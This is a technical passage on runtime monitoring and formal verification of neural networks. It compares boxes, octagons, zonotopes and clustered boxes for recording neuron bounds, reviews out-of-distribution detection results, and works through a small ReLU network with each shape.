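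Reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the data nor the network's function, but it can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose all 84 neurons stay within 0.1 of one another, and an output adds 42 of them and subtracts the other 42. Over the box, this output can reach 42. If the added and subtracted neurons alternate in the layer, the bounds on adjacent differences limit it to 42 × 0.1 = 4.2. If all the subtracted neurons come first, those bounds limit it only to 39.5.

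### Choosing which pairs to record

Reordering the neurons adds no differences to record, but any chain of 84 neurons still has 83 links between its ends. It is better to pick one neuron as a hub and record its difference from each of the others. This also takes 83 differences, but any two neurons are at most two links apart, so in the example they can differ by at most 0.2. The table compares the options for the output just described, with the subtracted neurons first.

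| Recorded set | Numbers, 40 neurons | Numbers, 84 neurons | Largest difference between any two of 84 neurons | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 80 | 168 | 1 | 42 |
| Box and adjacent differences | 158 | 334 | 1 | 39.5 |
| Box and differences from a hub | 158 | 334 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Box and all differences | 1,640 | 7,140 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Full octagon | 3,200 | 14,112 | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The hub uses as many recorded numbers as the chain and gives most of the benefit of the octagon. Comparing volumes would not show this, because for five neurons the chain and the hub both leave a volume of about 0.0014, even though the chain allows larger differences between particular neurons.

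Real layers may have no neuron that moves with all the others. An analyst could then measure the range of every pair's difference over the data, after rescaling, and keep the 83 pairs that connect all the neurons with the smallest total width. These pairs form a minimum spanning tree, which standard algorithms find quickly. For pairs that move in opposite directions, the analyst would use the sum instead of the difference.

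The analyst can also choose constraints based on the property to be proved. The analyst first runs the solver with only the box. If the solver finds neuron values that lead to a forbidden output, the analyst checks which pairs have a sum or difference outside the range seen in the data, adds those constraints and runs the solver again. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the solver finds a point that even the full octagon allows. Such a proof may need only a few of the 14,112 numbers.

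*PRIMA* (2021) describes a bound-propagating verifier that divides a layer into overlapping groups of a few neurons and computes a joint shape for each group. Because the groups overlap, a neuron can take part in several relations. Finding the exact set of values a group can take is generally intractable, so the verifier uses an octahedral shape, which extends the octagon's sums and differences to more than two neurons.

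### In the solver and in the monitor

Adjacent differences are easy to add to the MILP for the later layers. The neuron values n_1, …, n_d are already variables with bounds l_i ≤ n_i ≤ u_i. Each recorded difference adds two linear constraints:

n_(i+1) − n_i ≤ b_i and n_i − n_(i+1) ≤ −a_i.

For 84 neurons this makes 166 new constraints with two variables each, and no new 0-or-1 variables. A full octagon would add 13,944.

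The constraints can also remove 0-or-1 variables. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the next layer has the input z = n2 − n1 − 0.2. Over the box, z ranges over [−1.2, 0.8], so the neuron is unstable and needs a 0-or-1 variable. With the recorded difference, z lies in [−0.3, −0.1], so the neuron always outputs zero. The analyst has to compute this tighter range with a linear program, because interval arithmetic does not use the constraint on the difference.

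The monitor must check every constraint that the proof relies on. With 84 neurons, it computes 83 differences and makes 334 comparisons for each image. If the pairs are not adjacent, the monitor must first look up the two neurons in each pair, but the number of subtractions is the same.

### Principal axes and zonotopes

An analyst can also derive the directions from the data. The covariance matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, gives the principal axes of the cloud of points, and the analyst records the minimum and maximum along each axis. For the two neurons in the band, the axes lie along n1 + n2 and n2 − n1, and the recorded set is a rectangle along the diagonal with an area of about 0.2. This takes four numbers, as many as the original box, plus the axes themselves. The method also works for neurons that move in opposite directions or have different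 scales, and for any order of neurons, at least when the relation is close to linear.

The result is still a set of linear constraints, so it fits into a MILP, but each constraint now involves every neuron, which may slow the solver. For 84 neurons, the monitor needs 84² = 7,056 multiplications per image, far fewer than a large vision network needs.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the same covariance matrix to measure how far a point is from the average, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, present it as the remedy for monitors that check neurons one at a time. A limit on the distance gives an ellipsoid, whose curved surface can't be expressed exactly in a linear program. The usual statistical limit also leaves some of the training data outside the ellipsoid.

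A rectangle along principal axes is a special case of a zonotope. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck et al., 2025) fits more general zonotopes to a network's prediction errors, and the same method could enclose the values of a hidden layer. The user supplies the directions of the noise symbols, and a single linear program finds how far the zonotope must extend in each direction to contain every data point while keeping its total size small.

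In a comparison with intervals on ten prediction tasks, these zonotopes were much smaller when the outputs were strongly correlated, as in forecasts of a solar installation's power over the next four hours. On two tasks they were hardly smaller, apparently because the chosen directions didn't match the correlations. Zonotopes therefore need suitable directions to improve much on intervals, just as recording differences helps little if the wrong pairs of neurons are chosen.

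Zonotopes also make monitoring slower, because the monitor has to solve a linear program for each image. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered zonotopes and polyhedra for a monitor but chose boxes, partly because they are easier to store, build and check points against.

### Tighter sets and false warnings

Each added constraint gives an ordinary image another way to fall outside the recorded set. If N recorded images and one new image are independent draws from the same source, the new image is as likely as any other to have the highest value of a given neuron, so it exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1/(N + 1). With m recorded minima and maxima in total, the probability that it violates at least one is at most m/(N + 1). Lützow and colleagues use the same bound, with m as the number of fitted parameters.

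With 99,999 images and 84 neurons, the upper bound on the false-warning rate is 0.17% for the box, 0.33% for the box with adjacent differences and 14% for the octagon. At ten images a second, that would be up to one, two and 85 false warnings a minute, respectively. The real rates may be much lower, because one unusual image can violate many constraints at once.

The ceiling also requires independent images from the same source, a condition that driving data rarely meet. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 99,999 frames contain far fewer than 99,999 independent observations, and a different road or season counts as a different source. The pairs must also be fixed in advance. An analyst who uses the same images to pick them should either count all the candidate pairs or pick the pairs on one part of the data and count only the remaining images as N.

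In the solar forecasts, the zonotope had 42 parameters fitted to about 860 data points, while the simplest interval method had four. Lützow and colleagues could guarantee, with 90% confidence, that about 94% of new outputs would fall inside the zonotopes and 99% inside the simplest intervals. Intervals with the same 42 parameters had the same guarantee as the zonotopes, so the weaker guarantee comes from the number of parameters, not the shape. In tests across the tasks, zonotopes and intervals contained similar shares of new outputs.

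The convex hull of the recorded points is the tightest convex abstraction, so it lies inside the box, the octagon and every zonotope that contains those points. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that every test image fell outside the hull of the training images in a late layer with 64 values. A monitor based on this hull would have given a warning for every test image.

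Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how quickly this happens as the number of neurons grows. They randomly selected from the 512 late-layer values of an image classifier. With ten values, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the 50,000 training images. With 20 values the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero. For ImageNet, with a million training images, the shares were 90%, 26% and 1%.

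Their theory suggests that the training set has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep new points inside the hull. This holds even if the data lie on a thin curve, as long as the curve bends through all the dimensions. The hulls that Parameshwaran and Wang built from eight numbers per driving image may still contain most new points, but a hull over 84 neurons would probably exclude almost all of them.

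Adding a margin to each recorded bound reduces false warnings, but margins on differences add up along a chain. A margin of 0.02 on each link loosens the limit on the difference between neurons five places apart by 0.1. Another remedy is to warn only when more than a set number of neurons are out of range, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe for monitors based on each neuron's average and spread. This remedy doesn't suit a monitor that supports a proof, because the proof doesn't cover an input that violates even one of its constraints.

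A safer remedy is to remove constraints that the proof doesn't need. The analyst drops a recorded difference, runs the solver again and leaves the difference out if the proof still succeeds. The monitor then doesn't have to check that difference, so it gives fewer warnings and the proof covers more images.

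## Monitors that warn of unfamiliar images: many small boxes against octagons

A runtime monitor can be useful even without a proof. A classifier has to pick one of the classes it learned, even when the image shows something else, and its confidence isn't a reliable sign of whether the image belongs to any of them. For their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95.

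Monitors look for unfamiliar images in the hidden layers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) calls an input novel if its category is not one the model was trained to recognize. A monitor can miss a novel input or warn falsely about an image that the network classifies correctly. A tighter recorded set means fewer misses but more false warnings, so a better shape reduces one kind of error without adding much of the other.

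### Recording which neurons are on

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka reduce each ReLU neuron in a late layer to one bit, 1 if its value is positive and 0 otherwise. For each class, they collect the bit patterns of the training images that the network correctly assigns to that class. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor warns if the image's pattern is not in that class's collection.

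A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so an ordinary image can easily produce a new one. The monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. The table gives the results for a digit classifier that was wrong on 1.19% of the validation images. The last column is calculated from the other columns and this error rate.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong | Network's mistakes caught |
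|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

As the monitor became more tolerant, its warnings became more reliable, but it missed most of the network's mistakes. The trade-off was better for a stop-sign monitor that used the quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer with the most influence on the output. Allowing three neurons to differ cut the warnings from 32.92% of images to 4.58%, while the share of images that were both misclassified and flagged fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%.

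A collection of patterns can capture relations between neurons, for example that two neurons are never on together. But it doesn't record how large the neuron values are, so 0.01 counts the same as 100. Storing the patterns can also take a lot of memory. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka use binary decision diagrams, a compact graph representation, which they describe as practical up to about 200 neurons. *Outside the Box* reports that the method ran out of memory at 8 GB when applied to all 84 neurons of a layer. Cheng and colleagues describe a later version that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

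### One box for each cluster

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling record, for each class, the actual neuron values that correctly classified training images produce in a late layer. They divide these points into clusters and fit the smallest box around each cluster. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor accepts the answer if the image's values lie in at least one box of the predicted class. Boxes of other classes don't count, so an unfamiliar image whose values lie only in a "cat" box triggers a warning if the network classifies it as a dog.

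The clustering method is k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre is small. Henzinger and colleagues add clusters until the relative improvement in this sum falls below a threshold τ. If τ is 0.07, they stop when another cluster reduces the sum by less than 7%. A lower threshold gives more and smaller boxes.

The talk slides for *Outside the Box* show an example network with two hidden neurons and one box per class. The box for the first class is [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces the hidden values (0.5, 0.51), and the network predicts the first class. These values are inside the box, so the monitor accepts the prediction. The input (0.2, 0.3) leads to the same prediction, but its hidden values (0.2, 0.24) are outside the box, so the monitor warns.

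Several boxes can fit some sets more closely than one box can. Suppose two neurons each range over [0, 1], but at least one of them is always at 0.1 or below. Their possible values fill an L-shaped region, which two thin boxes cover exactly. An octagon can't do this because it is convex, so if it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also contain their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the L. The same is true of zonotopes and polyhedra.

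The octagon is better for neurons that rise together. The table compares the L with the diagonal band from the earlier example, where two neurons never differ by more than 0.1.

| Shape | Area for the band | Area for the L |
|---|---|---|
| The set itself | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One box | 1 | 1 |
| Octagon | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| Two boxes | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Ten boxes | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Even for the band, enough boxes come close to the octagon without recording any relation between the neurons. The number needed depends mainly on how many independent directions the data spread in. A long thin curve through 84 dimensions may need only a few dozen boxes, while a cloud that spreads in ten directions could need thousands.

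### Tests with classes left out

To test the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on only some of a data set's classes and gave it test images from all of them. They counted a warning as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong. This includes every novelty, since the network can't correctly classify an image from a class it never learned.

| Data set | Images | Classes | Watched neurons | τ | Time to check all test images |
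|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 283 in four layers | 0.07 | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 10 | 602 in five layers | 0.07 | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10 | 826 in four layers | 0.07 | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 84 in one layer | 0.3 | 9.2 s |

Each test set has at least 10,000 images, so checking one image takes less than a millisecond. Most of the computation is in the earlier clustering step, which took 2.5 to 3.5 minutes for each of the first three data sets.

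The simplest alternative is to reject any answer for which the network's confidence is below 0.9 or 0.99. This worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because its confidence tended to be as high for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones. Combining the confidence threshold with the boxes was not clearly better than using the boxes alone.

In another test, Henzinger and colleagues also used the test images of the known classes to fit the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false warnings, because a box monitor accepts every image used to build it. The monitor still often detected almost as many novelties as before, so the boxes could grow to include more familiar images without taking in many unfamiliar ones. This suggests that more training data would reduce false warnings with little loss in detection.

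Monitoring more layers also helped. The monitor checks each layer separately and accepts an image only if it passes at every one, so an extra layer can only add warnings. On MNIST, most of the added warnings were correct. The last layer alone was nearly enough when the network had been trained on most of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, no single layer did as well as a combination.

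### Octagons in one layer, boxes in four

*Outside the Box* also compares boxes with octagons on MNIST. Boxes in four layers detected more novelties than octagons in the second-to-last layer and gave fewer false warnings. The boxes took 2 seconds, while the octagons took 121.

This comparison changes both the shape and the number of layers. The same experiment also includes boxes in the second-to-last layer alone, so the two effects can be separated. If the boxes and octagons enclose the same clusters, each octagon lies inside the corresponding box, so the octagons reject every image that the single-layer boxes reject, and possibly others. The four-layer boxes also reject every image that the single-layer boxes reject, because the second-to-last layer is one of the four. Together with the reported result, this gives the following order, apart from possible ties with the single-layer boxes.

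| Monitor | Bounds per cluster in each watched layer, added up | Novelties detected | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, one layer | 80 | fewest | fewest |
| Boxes, four layers | 566 | most | between the others |
| Octagons, one layer | 3,200 | between the others | most |

In the experiment, bounding neurons in three more layers improved the monitor more than adding thousands of bounds on pairs of neurons within one layer. In the second-to-last layer, the octagons caught at least as many novelties as the boxes did, so the experiment doesn't show that a box is the better shape for a given layer.

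Enlarging the octagons would remove some false warnings but would not change this conclusion, because the octagons already detected fewer novelties than the four-layer boxes, and larger octagons would detect fewer still. The paper doesn't test octagons in all four layers. They would detect at least as many novelties as the four-layer boxes, but they would also give at least as many false warnings and take much longer to run. The result comes from one fairly easy data set, so it is weak evidence about networks whose neurons are more strongly related.

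### Enlarging the boxes

A familiar image often falls just outside a box because the training data didn't include a value quite that high or low. Henzinger and colleagues handle this with an enlargement factor, which widens every interval of a box by the same percentage. For each rejected image, they compute the factor at which the nearest box would just include it. They can then plot false warnings and missed novelties against the factor and choose a balance. On MNIST with five known digits, a factor of 0.09 removed all the false warnings. For the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they enlarged the boxes by 10% from the start.

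Enlarging an interval by a percentage of its width has no effect if the width is zero. If a ReLU neuron is off for every training image in a cluster, its recorded interval is [0, 0], and even a value of 0.001 still triggers a warning after the enlargement. Adding a fixed margin to both ends solves this, but the same margin may be too wide for one neuron and too narrow for another.

Propagated bounds can give each neuron a suitable margin. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, allows the values in an earlier layer, or the pixels themselves, to differ by up to Δ from those of a training image. A verification method then bounds how much each watched neuron's value could change, and the monitor records the resulting interval for each training image instead of a single value.

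For example, suppose a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and Δ is 0.1. A watched neuron that computes 2a − b has the value 0.6, but changes of up to Δ in a and b could move it anywhere in [0.3, 0.9], so it gets a margin of 0.3. A less sensitive neuron, which computes 0.1a, has the value 0.05 and can only move within [0.04, 0.06], so it gets a margin of 0.01.

The resulting monitor is guaranteed to accept every input within Δ of a training image. The same method works for on/off patterns. If a neuron's interval spans the on/off threshold, the monitor accepts both states of that neuron in that pattern.

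Cheng developed this method after testing monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images. Small changes in the light during the day caused false warnings, and Cheng considers a rate of around 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. The best ordinary monitor gave false warnings on 0.62% of images. With propagated margins, the rate fell to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, the average time between false warnings would rise from 16 to 80 seconds.

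Loose propagation can make a proof fail, but in a monitor it can widen the computed margins so much that the monitor accepts inputs it should reject, with no visible failure. Cheng found that some monitors gave no false warnings but also very few warnings of any kind. The implementation used boxes to compute the margins, though the paper lists zonotopes as an alternative. Tighter propagation would give the same guarantee with smaller margins, and so probably fewer misses.

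The best settings depend on how a user weighs the two kinds of error. *Monitizer* (2024), an open-source tool with a library of 19 monitors, searches for the settings that best meet an objective the user specifies.

### Counting exceeded bounds

The monitors described so far either accept an image or reject it. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina et al.) extends the method from *Outside the Box* to give a number instead. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) checks neurons throughout a network against their recorded ranges while the network processes an input, and *LoRA-BAM* (2025) puts box monitors on the small trainable layers that adapt a language model to a new task.

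Bahi Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, compare an image with every box of the predicted class and count how many of its values fall outside each box's intervals. The lowest count is the image's score, so an image inside any of the boxes scores zero. A variant adds up how far the values lie outside the intervals.

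Counting exceeded intervals matters because each box is built from very few images. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images, rounded down, so a CIFAR-100 class with 500 training images gets 22 clusters of about 23 images each. By the argument used earlier for recorded minima and maxima, a new image from the same source as a cluster falls outside a given neuron's interval with probability up to 2/24. Over the 512 neurons of the penultimate layer (the one just before the output), an ordinary image would therefore exceed up to about 43 intervals on average. A monitor that rejected every image outside the boxes would reject almost everything, but counting still separates an image that exceeds 40 intervals from one that exceeds 200.

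Small clusters are also a poor basis for octagons. An octagon over 512 neurons has 524,288 bounds, and here each bound would be computed from about 23 images.

The method also monitors convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every location in an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid with one value per location. Bounding every value separately would take many intervals, and moving an object slightly to the left could push many values outside theirs. Bahi Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore summarise each channel with its minimum, its maximum and the fraction of its values that are positive. In a layer with 512 channels of 4 × 4 locations, this reduces 8,192 values to 1,536.

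Clustering works poorly with so many dimensions, so they cluster the images on a smaller set of features, the fractions of positive locations. They then fit the boxes to the full set of summaries and the penultimate layer. *Outside the Box* instead clusters each layer on the same values that it bounds.

### How layers and clusters affect detection

The tests use the OpenOOD benchmark, where OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. Far-OOD images differ from the training images in both content and general appearance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they include digits, textures and scenes. Near-OOD images look similar to the training images but show other kinds of objects, such as the classes of CIFAR-100.

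The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Bahi Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer and added convolutional layers one at a time, beginning with the last.

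| Watched layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| With 1 convolutional layer | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| With 2 | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| With 3 | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| With 4 | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Monitoring extra layers made far-OOD images much easier to detect, but on CIFAR-100 it made near-OOD detection worse. The paper attributes this to earlier layers responding to edges, colours and textures. Far-OOD images differ from the training data in these respects but near-OOD images don't, so for near-OOD images the extra intervals add noise to the count. The MNIST finding that monitoring more layers is better therefore doesn't always hold.

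The choice of channel summary involves a similar trade-off. Using only the fraction of positive locations gave the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-10, 95.83, but the worst near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, 72.06. Combining all the summaries gave the best result in two of the four columns and avoided very low results in the others. The choice of clustering features mattered much less, changing results by at most about 1.4 points in any column.

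The number of clusters mattered only with some clustering methods. Complete linkage, the paper's default, repeatedly merges groups of images, using the distance between the two farthest members of two groups as the distance between the groups. This produces compact clusters that fit well into boxes. On CIFAR-10, more clusters improved detection of both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many images, more clusters slightly reduced near-OOD detection, probably because the minimum and maximum of a tiny cluster are unreliable.

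Single linkage instead measures the distance between two clusters by their two closest members, which tends to create long, thin clusters. Boxes around such clusters stay large however many clusters there are, and the number of clusters made almost no difference to the results. K-means, the method in *Outside the Box*, did worse than complete linkage.

### Boxes against other detectors

The next table compares the count with four other detectors on convolutional networks. Maximum probability uses the network's own confidence. Nearest neighbours stores the training images and measures the distance to the most similar ones. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to each class's average, using one covariance matrix for all classes. SCALE adjusts the network's internal values before computing a score. The weighted count is the average of the counts for all classes, weighted by the network's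 predicted probabilities. If a network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the counts are 10 and 50, the weighted count is 26.

| Detector (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 90.73 | 77.76 | 85.23 | 88.03 | 80.27 | 76.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.72 | 69.39 | 74.25 | 84.20 | 58.69 | 55.44 |
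| Nearest neighbours | 92.96 | 82.40 | 90.18 | 90.64 | 80.18 | 71.10 |
| SCALE | 86.39 | 81.42 | 96.53 | 84.84 | 80.99 | 81.36 |
| Box count | 94.47 | 88.03 | 91.83 | 90.67 | 77.45 | 75.54 |
| Weighted box count | 94.50 | 88.65 | 95.11 | 90.74 | 79.96 | 78.60 |

The weighted count is best or close to best in every column. Weighting helps most on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and where the network's top prediction is less certain. On two transformer image classifiers, which aren't convolutional, the weighted count scored 82.33 and 83.02 for near-OOD images, compared with 80.09 and 78.97 for the best of the other methods.

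The Mahalanobis detector is the only one in the table that explicitly models how neurons vary together, and it does much worse than the boxes. This suggests that fitting the data locally can matter more than recording how neurons relate across a whole class. But the poor result may be partly due to the detector's assumption that every class has the same spread and correlations. A modified version, RMDS, does far better, scoring 80.15 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

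The boxes also get much of their lead from the extra layers. When they use only the penultimate layer, they do about as well as nearest neighbours on far-OOD images. The box count scores 92.52 and 83.48 for the two CIFAR data sets, and nearest neighbours scores 92.96 and 82.40. In that case, the practical advantage of boxes is their small size, because the monitor stores a few intervals per cluster and can discard the training images.

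A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Catching 95% of near-OOD images with the weighted count means false warnings on 34% of familiar images for CIFAR-10 and 66% for ImageNet-1K. For far-OOD images, the rates are 20% and 22%. A car couldn't act on so many warnings, so a real system would need a much higher threshold and would miss many more unfamiliar images.

The benchmark also treats every image from another data set as something to detect. Ferreira and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so monitors should be judged by how many wrong predictions they catch. The tests in *Outside the Box* come closer to this standard.

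### The best shape for a warning and for a proof

Spurious points matter for different reasons in monitoring and in verification. Including a corner of a box where no real input ever produces values doesn't harm a monitor, though it may make a proof fail. An empty region where every output is safe doesn't hinder a proof, but unfamiliar images may produce values there, and the monitor would miss them.

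The Audi proof needed a shape that excluded particular combinations of neuron values leading to a forbidden output. A few bounds on differences between neurons may do this, even if they barely help detect unfamiliar images. For warnings, it may be more useful to spend the same computation on monitoring more layers. A proof that starts at layer l can use recorded bounds only on layer l and later layers, because the solver doesn't model the earlier ones.

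Several boxes can be used for both proofs and warnings, because the analyst can verify each box separately. But the two uses favour different box sizes. Very small boxes are easy to verify, yet most new images would fall outside all of them, so the proof would rarely apply. A detector avoids this problem by accepting images with some neuron values outside their intervals, whereas a proof covers only images whose values all lie within a box.

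An engineer can therefore record two sets from the same training images. One is a strict set of a few larger boxes, perhaps with some bounds on differences, and leaving it means the proof no longer applies. The other is a collection of small boxes with a count, and a high count means the image is unlike the training data. The car could, for instance, switch to a verified backup controller after the first signal and also save the image for retraining after the second.

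## One small ReLU network computed with all three shapes

Recording bounds requires only a shape and some data, but propagating bounds also requires a rule that carries the shape through every layer, and the result depends on the rule as much as on the shape. The three shapes give three different results even for a network with one input and two neurons, which is small enough to work through by hand.

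The input x ranges over [−1, 1], and the neurons compute

h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x).

If x is positive, h1 equals x and h2 is zero. If x is negative, h1 is zero and h2 equals −x. The sum h1 + h2 is therefore the absolute value of x, which ranges over [0, 1], and the difference h1 − h2 is x, which ranges over [−1, 1].

### The box

ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Both x and −x range over [−1, 1], so each neuron gets the interval [0, 1], which is exact.

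Interval arithmetic then gives [0, 2] for the sum and [−1, 1] for the difference. The sum cannot reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The range for the difference is exact because the network reaches both extremes, where one neuron is 1 and the other is 0.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly larger example in which the box is exact in the first layer and loose from the second onward, for the same reason.

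### The zonotope rule for ReLU

In a zonotope, the input is x = ε1. If a ReLU neuron's input z is never negative, the expression for z passes through unchanged, and if z is never positive, the output is zero. Only an unstable neuron, with bounds l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

Gehr and colleagues handled this case with a join, which finds one zonotope containing two others. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) found this method slow and imprecise. Their system, DeepZ, instead encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a strip between two parallel lines.

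Let the lines have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The line y = λ·z never rises above ReLU, so it can serve as the bottom of the strip. The gap between ReLU and this line is largest at one end of the interval. It is −λ·l at the lower end and (1 − λ)·u at the upper end, and the strip must be thick enough to cover both. Raising λ increases the first gap and reduces the second, so the strip is thinnest where they are equal:

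λ = u/(u − l), with thickness −u·l/(u − l).

To turn the strip into a zonotope, the analyst takes its middle line and adds a new noise symbol that moves the output up or down by half the thickness. Writing μ for that half, −u·l/(2(u − l)), the rule is

y = λ·z + μ + μ·ε_new.

The term λ·z keeps the output's dependence on the earlier noise symbols. The time to process one neuron grows linearly with the number of symbols. DeepZ used the rule on networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons, and it stores each coefficient as a small interval so that rounding errors can't invalidate a proof.

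For both neurons in the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. This gives

h1 = 0.25 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.25·ε2,
h2 = 0.25 − 0.5·ε1 + 0.25·ε3.

In the sum, the ε1 terms cancel and leave 0.5 + 0.25·ε2 + 0.25·ε3, which gives the exact range, [0, 1]. In the difference, the ε1 terms add up and give ε1 + 0.25·ε2 − 0.25·ε3, which ranges over [−1.5, 1.5], so the zonotope's bound is looser than the box's.

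This happens because the expression for h1 ranges over [−0.5, 1], although no ReLU output is negative. In general, the lower end is u·l/(u − l), because the line bounding the ReLU from below continues below zero when z is negative. A zonotope is therefore not always inside the box. Here the zonotope's set of pairs (h1, h2) has an area of 1.25, compared with 1 for the box.

Other slopes are also sound if the strip is thick enough. The table gives the results when both neurons use the same slope.

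| Slope λ | Range of h1 + h2 | Range of h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.25 | [0, 1.5] | [−1.25, 1.25] |
| 0.5 | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 0.75 | [0, 1.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| 1 | [0, 2] | [−3, 3] |

A slope of zero gives the same ranges as the box. As the slope rises from 0 to 0.5, the sum's range widens by as much as the difference's range narrows, and above 0.5 both ranges widen. Singh and colleagues chose the slope that minimises the strip's area, which is a sensible default but not the best choice for every later layer. Albarghouthi notes that it is hard to predict which approximation will work well in practice.

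### Splitting and joining an octagon

With octagons, the analyst can compute ReLU by cases, as it is defined. The analyst splits the set by the sign of x, computes each case, and then finds the smallest octagon around both by taking the looser of the two bounds on each quantity. The test x ≥ 0 is an octagon constraint, and the assignments h1 := x, h2 := −x and h := 0 are among the few that octagons handle exactly.

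| Quantity | Range if x ≥ 0 | Range if x ≤ 0 | After the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| h2 | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h1 + h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h1 − h2 | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] |

Both results are exact. The joined octagon is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has an area of 0.5 and is the smallest convex shape that contains the true values.

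Miné proves that this kind of join gives the smallest octagon when it follows closure, the cubic-time step that makes all implied bounds explicit. In the case x ≥ 0, for example, the constraints are h1 = x, x ≤ 1 and h2 = 0. None of them directly bounds h1 + h2, so without closure that sum would have no bound in this case and none after the join.

A layer with k unstable neurons can require 2^k cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons. The analyst can instead split and join one neuron at a time, and in this example the result is still exact. *Incrementally Closing Octagons* (2016) gives an algorithm that restores the implied bounds in quadratic time after one constraint changes. A layer of d neurons then takes cubic time, the same order as one full closure.

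Handling neurons separately can lose a proof, however. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* has a running example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the neurons

y1 = ReLU(z1), where z1 = x1 − x2 − 1,
y2 = ReLU(z2), where z2 = x1 + x2 + 1.

The property to prove is y2 ≥ y1, which means the network always picks the second class. It is true because z2 − z1 = 2·x2 + 2, which is never negative. The box fails to prove it because it gives y2 − y1 the range [−1, 3]. The zonotope represents z2 − z1 exactly, but after ReLU it gives y2 − y1 the range [−1.25, 3.25], so it fails too. An octagon that considers every combination of signs gives [0, 3] and proves the property.

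If the analyst handles one neuron at a time, the order matters. Suppose y1 comes first. When z1 is negative, y1 is zero and z2 can be as low as −1, so the join has to allow z2 to be 1 below y1, and the proof fails. If y2 comes first, y2 ≥ z1 holds for either sign of z2, so it still holds after the join. Splitting on the sign of z1 then gives y2 ≥ y1 in both cases.

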